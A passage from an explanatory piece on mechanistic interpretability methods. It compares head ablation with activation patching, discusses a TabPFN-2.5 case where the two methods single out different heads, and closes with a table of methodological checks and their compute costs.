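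The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation type. Each computation type had just 25 problems, built from fixed templates, and the transfer results for heads lack complete confidence intervals. Quirke tested only selected heads, so feed-forward layers or wider combinations of components might carry the instruction. The results show that the first three findings don't establish the fourth, but these models may still have a transferable instruction.

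### Ablation and patching can point to different heads

Copying in a head's output from another run, usually called patching, can also give different results from ablation about which heads matter. Like counterfactual ablation, patching misses a head that adds about the same amount on both prompts. But it can detect redundant heads that ablation misses. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the right answer's lead, for a total of 4. Zeroing either one leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays the same. If each head subtracts 3 on the other prompt, copying in either output lowers the lead from 4 to −1 and flips the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, without further assumptions, the size of the patching effect doesn't limit the size of the ablation effect, or vice versa.

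A successful patch also doesn't prove that a head is the only route to the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises studies that call a component "the" mechanism on this evidence.

Gupta and colleagues ran both tests on TabPFN-2.5, the model for tables in which two heads with equally concentrated attention had very different ablation effects. It has 18 layers with three heads each, numbered 0 to 2. One task was to predict $a \times b + c$ from three columns. Among the heads numbered 2, ablating the one in layer 0 had the largest effect, 0.076 standard deviations. For patching, they altered part of the input and copied in one head's output from the run on the original data. Patching had its largest effect in layer 6, at 0.228 standard deviations.

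Gupta and colleagues describe this as one head that is most necessary at one layer and most able to restore the prediction at another. But each layer has its own weights, so head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 6 are separate heads that share only a number. The simplest reading is that ablation picked out one head and patching picked out another. The layer-0 head may produce much the same output for both versions of the input, in which case patching would miss it. The layer-6 head may carry the altered information but have a small ablation effect because other components can substitute for it. Gupta and colleagues don't test either explanation.

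For heads 0 and 1, the two methods agreed on layers 12 and 13. On a second task with 50 columns, ablating the heads numbered 2 had the largest effect in layer 16. Copying in the original outputs of some late heads moved the prediction further from the original prediction. With only two synthetic tasks, it's unclear how often the methods disagree in this model.

### The checks and their costs

The times in the table are Quirke's estimates for one model and one problem type on an A100 graphics processor.

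| Check | Error it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report log-probability or logit difference as well as accuracy | Missing damage near a floor or ceiling | Almost none, since the runs are the same |
| Choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another | Effects inflated by lucky selection | A second set of prompts |
| Compare with many random sets from the same layers | Mistaking ordinary damage for a special role | No extra runs if single-head effects are reused; one run per set if heads are masked together |
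| Test other tasks that the model does well | Mistaking general damage for a task-specific effect | Extra runs for every added task, including the controls |
| Patch between matched inputs as well as ablating | Missing heads that only one method detects | Matched inputs and a second pass over the heads |
| Restore the head's output at the prompt or answer positions | Misjudging when the model needs the head | 22 to 60 minutes |
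| Copy the output into a prompt that needs a different operation, with matched controls | Mistaking a necessary input for the computation itself | 1 to 2 hours |
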